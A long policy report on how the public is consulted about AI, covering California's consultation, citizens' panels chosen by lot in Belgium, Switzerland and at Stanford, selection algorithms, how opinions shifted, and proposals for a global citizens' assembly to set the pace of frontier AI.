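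About one in five Americans aged 65 and over has a job or is looking for one. If the same is true in California, people of that age make up about 6% of the state's workforce of nearly 20 million. A group of 100 people that matched the workforce would then include six people aged 65 and over, compared with 19 in a group that matched the adult population. Matching the workforce would also leave out people who are fully retired, full-time carers and people who are too ill to work. The announcement does not explain how strictly officials would apply this rule.

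A workforce sample suits a discussion of jobs, where workers have the most at stake, but the strongest themes in the final report were company accountability, resources and safety. Retired people also pay electricity bills and may have AI systems read their medical scans, so they have as much at stake in those subjects as most workers do. A sample of all adults would have suited these results better. California has used one before. In 2023, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* brought together more than 700 people chosen to represent the whole state.

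Quotas could have corrected the mix of ages and occupations in the live groups, but only by selecting from people who had already volunteered. A warehouse worker who signs up for an online discussion of AI policy may have little in common with colleagues who would never consider it.

### Comparison with a survey of the state's adults

The Carnegie California survey covered 1,601 adults, who answered in English or Spanish in June and July 2025. YouGov matched and weighted them to resemble the state's adults in age, sex, race and education, and also weighted them by their 2024 vote. People opt in to YouGov's panel, so the survey has some of the consultation's weaknesses, but its respondents did not choose the topic. Carnegie California also helps to develop Engaged California, so the survey is not a fully independent check on the consultation.

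| Leading theme in the consultation | Closest results in the survey |
|---|---|
| Hold AI companies accountable for harm | 79% supported protecting whistleblowers who report illegal uses of AI |
| Protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources | 35% named climate and environmental effects among their greatest worries, and 35% named the energy costs of data centres |
| Set rules for the safe use of AI | Majorities put safety before innovation |

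The consultation and the survey broadly agree on accountability and safety. They differ on the environment, which was a leading theme in the consultation but one of the less common worries in the survey, far behind privacy (72%) and fraud (65%).

The age of the participants is an unlikely explanation. The youngest and oldest adults in the survey differed by only 3 points in their concern about AI's effects on the climate, compared with 32 points for elections. Other explanations are more plausible. Disputes over data centres grew in the year between the two exercises. People can also support a policy without counting the problem among their greatest worries. Klaus and colleagues suggest that the low figures may partly reflect a lack of awareness, which discussion could change. The consultation may also have attracted more environmentalists.

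Jobs show the opposite pattern. In the survey, 69% supported policies to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and half of all respondents supported them strongly. Strong support was highest among adults under 30, at 58%. The consultation's three leading themes do not reflect this.

The state could test its results cheaply by polling a probability sample on the main recommendations at the same time as the consultation. Any remaining differences between the two sets of answers could still come from the live discussions, but not from a year's gap or changes in the questions.

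### What the state has done with the results

On 21 May, Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to incorporate the consultation's findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves them wide discretion. The order also set tasks that did not depend on the findings. For example, it directed the state's employment department to track AI-related layoffs, according to the Miami Herald's *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers* (2026).

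Much of the year's legislation was finished before the report came out. Newsom signed Adam's Law, on children's use of chatbots, in September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced new protections for workers on 30 September, two weeks before the report. Officials could have read the questionnaire answers over the summer, but the public could not yet compare the new laws with the findings.

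In November the state released proposals for independent oversight of AI companies, enforceable safety standards and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. They fit the consultation's themes of accountability and safety, but the overlap is weak evidence that the consultation influenced them. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) traces them to a separate executive order from September and credits state agencies and independent experts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027.

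### Assembly Bill 2103

A new law may make future consultations easier to judge. Assembly Bill 2103, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, makes Engaged California a permanent programme from 1 January 2027. Newsom signed it, and it became law on 19 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026).

The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in April. That version let legislative leaders and a member of the governor's cabinet choose topics, and barred outside funders from any part in the choice. It also required the Office of Data and Innovation to give a legislative committee an annual report on each deliberation, covering:

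- the participants' demographics and how the office identified them
- the outcomes and recommendations
- what had happened since to the previous year's deliberations.

The follow-up requirement matters as much as the demographic one because it could make the office explain in 2027 what happened to the AI recommendations.

The April version required the office to seek a "diverse group of participants", which is weaker than requiring a representative group. A diverse group can include people of every age and occupation and still have far too many of some and too few of others. "Demographics" would normally cover age and sex but not experience with AI. For a consultation on AI, the office would also need to report participants' experience with AI, for example by publishing how many had never used a chatbot.

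## Citizens' panels on AI chosen by lot

The responses to California's consultation came from people who chose to answer. Organisers of a citizens' panel instead invite people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population. Governments, universities and companies have run several such panels on AI since 2023. Quotas have usually given older people a reasonable share of the places. But organisers in Belgium and Switzerland and at Stanford University set no quota for experience with AI, and chatbot users were far more common on Stanford's panel than among the public.

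### How the selection works

Most panels go through four steps:

1. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, usually by letter.
2. A small share of them volunteer. In 2024 Belgium sent 16,200 letters for a panel on AI and 1,170 people signed up, about 7%, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).
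3. Organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education. For a panel of 40, they might require between 19 and 21 women.
4. A computer draws the members at random from the volunteers, within the quotas.

This is usually called stratified selection. Quotas are necessary because volunteers differ from the public. Graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people, as Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) note in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*.

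Older people and people who don't use AI may be less likely to volunteer for a panel on AI. In the hypothetical example below, organisers invite 10,000 people to fill a panel of 100. Among people under 65, 5% of AI users and 2.5% of non-users volunteer. Among people 65 and over, 4% of users and 2% of non-users do.

| | Invited | Volunteers | Panel without quotas | Panel with an age quota | Panel with quotas for age and AI use combined |
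|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, use AI | 4,800 | 240 | 65 | 60 | 48 |
| Under 65, don't use AI | 3,200 | 80 | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| 65 and over, use AI | 500 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 65 and over, don't use AI | 1,500 | 30 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Share aged 65 and over | 20% | 14% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Share who don't use AI | 47% | 30% | 30% | 32% | 47% |

The age quota brings older people up to their proper share but raises the share of non-users by only two percentage points. It also removes two younger non-users, because it takes places from everyone under 65.

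Separate quotas for age and AI use would not fully solve the problem either. A panel could meet both quotas with 20 older users and 47 younger non-users, but include no older non-users. A random draw would rarely produce such an extreme panel, but organisers who want to include older non-users should set a quota for that combination.

### Making volunteers' chances more equal

Quotas give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others. In the last column of the example, half of the older non-users who volunteer get a place, compared with a fifth of the younger users who do. Some of this inequality is unavoidable, but Flanigan and colleagues found that the usual selection method created much more of it than the quotas required.

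That method picked members one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's overall chance of getting on it. The new algorithm considers whole panels:

1. It assembles a set of possible panels, each of which meets every quota.
2. It gives each panel a probability, chosen so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a place has as high a chance as possible.
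3. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on.
4. It draws one panel at random, using those probabilities.

Suppose a panel of two must include exactly one person over 65 and exactly one non-user. The volunteers are an older non-user, an older user, a younger non-user and two younger users. The only possible panels pair the older non-user with either of the younger users, or the older user with the younger non-user. If these three panels are equally likely, the older non-user has a two-in-three chance of being chosen and everyone else has a one-in-three chance. No other lottery gives the volunteer with the lowest chance better odds. Picking the first member at random, and then a partner who meets the requirements, would give each of the younger users only a 30% chance.

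Real panels have more quotas, and the differences are much larger. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on data from ten panels. In one, organisers had to choose 110 members from 1,727 volunteers, so an equal lottery would have given everyone a 6.4% chance. The volunteers least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under the old method and a 2.6% chance under the new one. In nine of the ten panels, the old method gave some volunteers almost no chance.

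However, the algorithm is fair only to volunteers. In the example above, 9,630 of the 10,000 people invited have no chance of being selected because they did not volunteer.

### How volunteers differ from other people

Data from a Swiss assembly show part of this difference. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 of the 7,000 people invited answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend. Graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers. People well to the right politically made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. The final draw reduced the share of graduates to 38%, but only 8% of the assembly's members were well to the right.

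The bigger loss probably came earlier, when nine in ten people did not answer the questionnaire. Of those who did, 87% had used an AI tool in the past year. The EPFL AI Center suggests that the technical subject discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with it. People also had to answer online, which is a poor way to reach those who are offline. The questionnaire asked about AI use, so the centre could have set a quota for AI use, but it balanced the assembly by age, sex, education, politics and canton instead. The centre did not report how many of the 40 members had used AI.

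Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger exercise with Meta in October 2023. It was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same survey before and after they discuss a subject. Over a weekend, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels, and about 9% of the people it first interviewed took part.

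Of the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In Pew's 2023 survey, only about a third of adults under 30 and 4% of those 65 and over had used ChatGPT. The Stanford question covered more chatbots, and some participants may have tried one after hearing about the event, but the excess of users is still too large to ignore. It remained after reweighting by age, sex, race and education. Results for opinions that depend on AI use therefore probably don't generalise to each country's population, although Chang and colleagues say their results do.

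### Places reserved for young people

Quotas can give a group more places than its share of the population. Belgium set aside about a third of the places on its panel for people aged 16 to 24, partly because 16-year-olds were about to vote in European elections for the first time. Of the 60 members, 23 (38%) were in this age group, which makes up about an eighth of Belgians aged 16 and over. Another 12 members were 65 or over, close to the target for that group.

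The European Commission's citizens' panels have traditionally reserved a third of their places for people aged 16 to 25. The latest panel, on democratic resilience, met in autumn 2026 and discussed AI among other subjects. It had around 150 members from all 27 EU countries, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. A third of those places would be 50, whereas a panel that mirrored the population would have fewer than 20 members aged 16 to 25. *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, by Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, lists the number of members under 29 among the panel's key figures, which suggests that the age limit may have changed.

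Reserving places for young people also brings in more AI users. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, 64% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, compared with 33% of everyone aged 16 to 74. If young people held a third of the places and the other members were representative of people aged 25 to 74, about 40% of the panel would be users. Organisers could correct this modest overrepresentation with a quota for AI use.

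Young people have less influence at elections, which is a good reason to reserve extra places for them. But a panel with reserved places no longer mirrors the public, so a headline such as "70% of members agreed" could mislead. Organisers could avoid this by publishing votes by age group or reweighting them to match the population.

The 2026 panel also tried to reach people who ignore letters. The European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe* explains that recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places in every member state. A recruiter at the door can tell a hesitant 75-year-old that the panel requires no technical knowledge. The Commission also gave the panel the results of an open online debate, so people who had chosen to join that debate could still influence what panel members discussed.

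### How members learn about AI

Panel members with little experience of AI need some way to catch up. On the first day of Belgium's panel, members saw practical demonstrations of AI in 15 fields, including health, defence, the media and job placement, and could question the presenters. The organisers wanted everyone to start with a similar understanding of what AI does in practice, and deliberately left out how it works technically.

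The range of fields was so wide that even members who used AI regularly probably had something to learn. The members wrote in their report that some of them had experience with AI and others had none, and called this mixture "an excellent resource". The report does not give the size of either group.

The Swiss assembly relied on talks by experts and politicians instead, and its members noted with some pride that they had deliberated without using AI. Stanford gave participants written and video briefings and let them question panels of experts. After the 2023 event, the share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to produce false information) rose from 34% to 50%. The share rose from 40% to 60% in Germany but only from 25% to 33% in Brazil, so many participants still lacked this basic knowledge.

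In Britain, the non-profit Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI with only 11 members, who attended public talks and debates in London during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They heard experts talking to each other, as well as presentations prepared for beginners. A panel this small is cheap to run and can work closely together, but it cannot represent much variety. Each member is 9% of the panel, so percentages by age or AI use would mean little.

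In each case, someone had to decide what members would see and hear. In Belgium, the organisers let members write their questions before asking experts to respond, which limited the organisers' control. But the guest speakers and advisers they thanked came mainly from universities, public agencies, hospitals and technology companies, including Microsoft. The listed affiliations include no trade union or digital rights group. A Microsoft employee also sat on the committee that oversaw the process.

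The EPFL AI Center organised and partly funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The assembly then proposed long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. Members may well have reached this view on their own, since universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the earlier survey. Members also rated EPFL highly for neutrality, but people new to a subject find it hard to notice what a speaker has left out, so their approval is weak evidence of balance. A better safeguard would be to let critics of AI choose some of the speakers and demonstrations, including examples of AI failing.

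### How opinions changed

The panels with published before-and-after results became more favourable to AI. The table gives Belgium's results as average scores from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete agreement, and those from Stanford's 2023 event with Meta as percentages.

| Panel | Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgium | The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
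| Belgium | AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Stanford, Brazil | AI has a positive impact | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Stanford, Germany | AI has a positive impact | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Stanford, Spain | AI has a positive impact | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Stanford, United States | AI has a positive impact | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The Swiss assembly also reported a shift in favour of AI, but its main report does not give the size.

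The Belgian changes are large, but the panel had no comparison group. Members may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or they may have responded to 15 demonstrations of AI doing something useful. In the British experiment with ChatGPT, less than half an hour of helpful tasks made people feel less threatened by AI. Some members may also have wanted to please organisers they had come to like. The Belgian report does not break down the changes by age or earlier AI use, so it cannot show whether the 12 oldest members changed more than the 23 youngest.

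More trust did not lead to calls for less regulation. The Belgian members still listed lower pay and higher unemployment among the risks of AI, and suggested a tax on robots to help pay for training. The Swiss assembly asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI systems, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Similarly, in the American surveys, even heavy AI users mostly wanted more regulation.

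Stanford's event is better evidence of what discussion does because it had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys but did not join the discussions. They had also said they were interested in attending, so the comparison separates the effect of discussion from the enthusiasm of volunteers. The comparison is imperfect because 74% of the control group completed the study, but only 39% of the people invited to the discussions did.

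Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. The clearest effect was on a proposal to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user. Compared with the control group, support for it fell by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain. Most other opinions changed little. In the United States, only four of the 36 proposals showed a statistically significant effect, and about two would be expected by chance alone.

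### Did non-users change their minds more?

Chang and colleagues are unusual in comparing people by both age and earlier chatbot use. Before the discussions, American users were 20 to 30 points more likely than non-users to say that people should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships. They were also about 20 points more likely to want chatbots to seem human. In Brazil, Germany and Spain, users and non-users mostly agreed.

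After the discussions, the gaps generally narrowed slightly, but non-users were not always the ones who moved:

- In the United States and Germany, both groups moved towards each other.
- In Brazil, gaps narrowed mainly because non-users became more supportive of the proposals.
- In Brazil and Spain, users and non-users moved further apart on whether chatbots should be allowed to give offensive answers.

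There is therefore little sign that non-users simply adopted the views of more experienced participants. But the evidence is limited, because the report mostly describes these changes in words and does not compare them with changes among users and non-users in the control group.

Differences by age lasted longer. Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more likely than older participants to support proposals such as allowing romantic use of chatbots, and discussion reduced these gaps only a little. In Germany, participants aged 18 to 24 moved further from everyone else on whether chatbots should seem human, but that group had only about 28 members, so a few people could have produced the change. The report's oldest group starts at 55, which hides any difference between people still at work and people in their eighties.

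Age and AI use also overlap. If most of the younger Americans were users, the comparisons by age and by AI use may partly describe the same disagreement. Researchers would need to compare users and non-users of the same age to separate age from use.

The event also turned some non-users into users. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so nearly three in ten of the non-users tried one. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of participants in Turkey who used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% in a 2024 forum that Stanford and Meta held in five countries outside the United States. By the final survey, panel members may therefore have more experience with AI and be less typical of the public, which is a reason to record their experience before the first briefing.

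### Who speaks, and what helps people take part

Quotas can give each group a fair share of the seats, but confident AI users could still dominate the discussion, whether or not they know more than the others. The reports on the Belgian, Swiss and 2023 Stanford panels do not break down speaking time by age or experience with AI, so it is unclear how often this happens.

High average ratings for a discussion can hide the experiences of members who struggled to contribute. One Belgian member abstained on one of the panel's nine messages, although he agreed with its content, because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate. Others said they knew too little about economics to say much about AI's effects on the economy.

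Organisers use several methods to even out how much each person speaks. The Swiss members agreed rules on speaking time and did an exercise about inequality within the group. Stanford's online platform manages a queue of speakers and prompts people who have stayed silent. It applies the same rules to everyone and costs little to run for hundreds of small groups. But Meta describes the platform as moderated by AI, which may deter people who are sceptical of AI.

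Practical support matters even before discussion begins. Belgium paid each member €320 for six days, more a thank-you than a wage. It also provided childcare, meals, hotel rooms for people who lived far away, and the right to bring a companion. People could sign up by post or telephone as well as online, and staff called everyone who was selected. All 60 members came to the first session, and only three dropped out later. Nobody can tell how much the payment contributed to this attendance, because everyone received the same package of support.

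### What the sponsors did with the results

Belgium's panel came too late to change the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act before the first session in February 2024. According to a Press Club announcement, there was still "some distance" between the members' concerns and the Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. The panel held its final session in April. Its members had asked for their work to be followed up, but the Belgian government, which had invited them, lost its leading role in EU negotiations when its presidency of the Council of the EU ended in June.

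Company sponsors can act faster, but they choose the questions. At its 2023 forum, Meta asked participants how chatbots should behave, which is useful for designing a product, but not who should pay when a chatbot causes harm. Meta says the forums inform its decisions and gives one specific example, a tool for muting speech in its virtual worlds that followed an earlier forum on harassment. A company representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real". Outsiders could test that commitment against the forums' results. In 2023, for example, participants in all four countries favoured limiting chatbots to friendly companionship instead of romance, with average support between 7.4 and 8.2 out of 10 before the discussions. Meta could publish a list of such results, showing which it had followed and why it had rejected the others.

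In November 2025 Stanford held a joint forum for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an agent's action before it was completed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives a similar account. Neither summary includes percentages or compares participants by age or AI use.

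The companies' published responses were friendly but vague. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which commits the company to nothing new. Stanford announced another forum for 2026 with more companies, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

Governments have the advantage of being able to turn a recommendation into law. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people for online discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists this as a poll on using AI to improve the integrity of information. That July, Taiwan passed a law against online fraud, which placed new duties on platforms that carry advertisements. The subject and timing suggest a link between the discussions and the law, though fraud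 was already a prominent political issue.

The British panel had no sponsor with the power to act on its recommendations. At an event in March 2024, four months after the panel met, Connected by Data (2024) said the panel was still having "a ripple effect" on policy discussions, but that is the organiser's own judgement. Three panel members also spoke at the event.

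## The proposal for a global citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' panel in Belgium or Switzerland can advise its own government, but most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. People elsewhere are affected by what those companies build but have no vote in either country. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay co-written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments and would set the pace of frontier AI (the most advanced systems).

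### Why nobody slows down alone

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that frontier AI needed pacing, and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang argue that this will not stop the race, because the companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing each fear that a rival will carry on.

They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The stag represents a shared slowdown, and the hare represents the lead that a company or country gains by racing on.

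Trust matters so much because even a small doubt about each rival can make racing the better choice. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3, and slowing down while someone else races is worth 0. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the chance that every rival also slows down is above 75%. With five rivals who are each 90% likely to slow down, independently of one another, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so racing is better. If each is 95% likely, the chance rises to 77%, and slowing down is better.

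Landemore and Tang conclude that the AI race needs verification and a witness all sides believe, not a world government. Evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival.

However, the argument depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks racing alone is worth 5, it will race even when it fully trusts its rivals, and no witness can change that. Some American officials seem to think this way. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission who said the country needed to win the race "absolutely".

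### How a global assembly could work

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a plan for a worldwide statement of what AI is for. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
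3. Countries hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

The United Nations would convene the global assembly. No court could enforce the assembly's text against governments or companies, but campaigners and governments could cite it, as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips.

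The closest precedent for choosing and informing the members comes from climate policy. According to *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), the Global Citizens' Assembly chose 100 people by lot for an assembly linked to the COP30 climate summit, and they spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject.

An assembly on the pace of AI would have to judge which systems are safe enough to accelerate, which is harder than choosing "faster" or "slower" for all of them. In a Japanese television interview summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that forms of AI known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems nobody understands well should go to the safe ones instead.

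The chatbot stage is a poor fit for people who don't use AI. By Landemore's figures, ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. The world has roughly 5.8 billion adults. Even if every user were an adult and nobody used more than one of these chatbots, about half of the world's adults would use none of them.

Landemore accepts that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But correcting it took more than a century in some countries, and a first draft influences all later discussion. Non-users would do better if the assemblies started without a draft, or at least from a second draft written by people who had never used a chatbot.

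### The Citizens' Track on AI

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign by research institutes and civic groups, including Connected by Data and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The system it proposes would link many local discussions to international meetings and include a global assembly. The campaign published its white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 stakeholders attended the two-day meeting.

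The white paper's main idea, which Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, summarises, is the "docking point", a fixed place in an official process where leaders hear and consider what citizens have concluded. The campaign's submission to the UN gave examples:

- Exhibition space for the results of earlier public discussions, and speaking slots for people who represent them.
- Live video links through which members of local panels could question experts at the Dialogue.
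- In later years, a formal route for a transnational assembly to influence the agenda.
- Public feedback on how the Dialogue had used citizens' views.

Davies also listed the groups missing from global discussions of AI. They include the young, the old, and people who are offline or don't use AI but whose work, schooling or health care it already affects. In the submission, Davies asked funders to pay for local organisations that can reach people without internet access.

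Some evidence suggests that local discussions can change policy. In 2025 Britain's education department commissioned discussions of generative AI in classrooms, and more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. The pupils stressed the importance of relationships with teachers, and Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. Davies's organisation worked on the project, so an outside account would be more convincing. The campaign's case book covers over 80 public discussions of AI with more than 200,000 participants, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), but the number of participants does not show how many decisions changed.

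The UN Dialogue also has little power that it could give to a citizens' assembly. MAP-AI, a project that promotes wider participation in AI governance, describes it as a space for discussion and for voluntary, non-binding commitments. The next one is due in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A citizens' assembly could present its findings there, but governments would be free to ignore them.

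### How old a world assembly would be

The world's adults are much younger than the voters in most rich countries. The table compares the approximate share of the world's adults in each age group, from UN population estimates, with the Voter Poll's early figures for voters in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

| Age | World's adults | Japan's adults | American midterm voters |
|---|---|---|---|
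| 18–29 | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| 30–49 | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| 50–64 | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| 65+ | 15% | 34% | 35% |

An assembly of 100 people with the same age mix as the world's adults would have 26 members under 30 and 15 aged 65 or over. Japan's adult population is about as old as the American electorate, but Japan's is old because of low birth rates and long lives, while the American electorate is old mainly because of low turnout among the young.

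Even a global assembly would leave out most young people if it admitted only adults. About 2.4 billion people, nearly three in ten worldwide, are under 18.

In the United States, a younger group would usually contain more AI users. That is much less certain worldwide, because many young people live in countries where few people are online. The UN's telecommunications agency estimated that about three-quarters of the world's people used the internet in 2025, but only about a quarter of people in low-income countries did. The hypothetical figures below show how this could affect an assembly.

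| | Share of world's under-30s | Under-30s who use AI | Share of world's over-65s | Over-65s who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected countries | 30% | 65% | 60% | 25% |
| Poorly connected countries | 70% | 15% | 40% | 2% |
| World | 100% | 30% | 100% | 16% |

The age gap in AI use is 40 percentage points in the well-connected countries but only 14 worldwide. In this example, a 70-year-old from a well-connected country is more likely to use AI than a 20-year-old from a poorly connected one. A global assembly of 100 people would include about 18 non-users under 30 and 13 non-users aged 65 or over. Based on Pew's rates of chatbot use, a group of 100 American voters would include about 4 non-users under 30 and 27 aged 65 or over.

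An age quota would therefore do little to balance members' experience with AI. Organisers would need quotas for country and for AI use or internet access, and would have to recruit in person in many places.

A world assembly might also choose a faster pace than Landemore and Tang expect. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But in the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people in India and China, which have more than a third of the world's adults, had no clear preference for safety over innovation. Landemore expects some of this disagreement and contrasts Western caution with a greater emphasis on development in Africa and India.

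### Lafont's objection

Supporters of selection by lot argue that it gives everyone the same chance of a place, whatever their wealth or education, and that members can learn what they need to know. In a world assembly with 1,000 places, that chance would be about one in 5.8 million. Even if organisers drew 1,000 new members every year, a person's chance of serving over 60 years would be roughly one in 100,000. An equal chance is a fair way to share out places, but nearly everyone would still have no part in the decision.

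In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if an assembly's decisions are binding, everyone else must defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Selecting members who resemble the public doesn't solve this problem, because learning and discussion are meant to change their minds. Members of Belgium's panel, for example, came to trust AI much more. Other Belgians heard none of the same presentations, so the members' opinions of AI may have ended up quite unlike the public's.

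Deference to the assembly is especially hard to justify to people with little experience of AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may be unable to tell whether the members learned something important or simply came to trust the experts who briefed them, while a software engineer who disagrees with the assembly can at least check its reasoning.

Tang accepts part of the objection. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang notes that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most people uninvited. Tang proposes other places to take part, including offline ones, whose participants would pass what they know to the assembly. This would improve throughput legitimacy by opening the process to outsiders, but they would contribute information without having a vote.

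Landemore's referendums better address input legitimacy, because everyone could vote to reject an assembly's proposals. But the plan includes referendums only where possible, and many governments would not allow a free vote on AI. The votes would also take place before the global assembly, so people could not use them to reject its final text.

A more modest reply is that the assembly would only advise. Lafont objects to assemblies making binding decisions, but she sees a use for those that alert the public to a problem or challenge what officials have done. The Citizens' Track fits that role well, though an assembly that set the pace of AI development would not.

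Another criticism is that citizens' assemblies are temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on lotteries and short deliberations, and too little on the lasting publics that influence how people behave. A trade union or a pensioners' association can return to an issue for years, which matters when companies release new models every few months.

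### Who would enforce its decisions

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, doubt that any global authority could enforce an assembly's decisions. They would rather build up public participation close to where organisations use AI. A city council can, for example, cancel a contract for a system that its residents reject. Local assemblies are no substitute for a global one on how fast a company in California trains its next model, however, because a city council has no power over that decision.

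Landemore and Tang can reply that a stag hunt needs assurance more than force, but Tang's own example suggests otherwise. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) gives the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as its example of successful cooperation. The protocol was a binding treaty between governments, with trade restrictions on countries that stayed out.

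A company that followed the assembly might even be punished for it. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. The companies later signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, but any companies that agree to slow down still face the threat of antitrust cases.

Democracy Without Borders describes an older proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide citizens' assembly, or add one to the board. This would be easier to enforce, because a board has the legal power to give orders to the company's managers. But it would not bind competitors, and OpenAI would have to agree to it.

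Enforcement mainly affects output legitimacy. An assembly could be representative and well run and still fail to solve the problem it was set up for.

### Cost and speed

The cost would be small compared with what the industry spends on politics. If each of 1,000 members cost $20,000 for travel, interpreters and pay, the total would be $20 million, less than a sixth of what the super PAC Leading the Future had raised by the end of 2025. The source of the money is a bigger problem. Landemore asks technology companies for money and infrastructure, and wants the UN to ensure they do not end up owning the process. But company sponsors have usually chosen the questions at such events, and the Citizens' Track was still looking for funds in May, according to Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026).

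A stronger objection is that assemblies are slow. Landemore proposes the chatbot consultation because assemblies in many countries would take years, but this fastest stage excludes people who don't use chatbots. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues in response that panels chosen by lot can reconvene quickly, citing ten European panels with about 2,000 members in total. However, permanent institutions handled recruitment and translation for those panels, and a world assembly would first have to build its own.

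A better reply is to give the assembly questions that don't need quick answers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to handling emergencies. For example, members could decide in advance that no company should train a larger model while evaluators can still get its current one to help design a biological weapon. Evaluators could then apply that rule within days. This would also answer Landemore and Tang's complaint that companies set their own thresholds.

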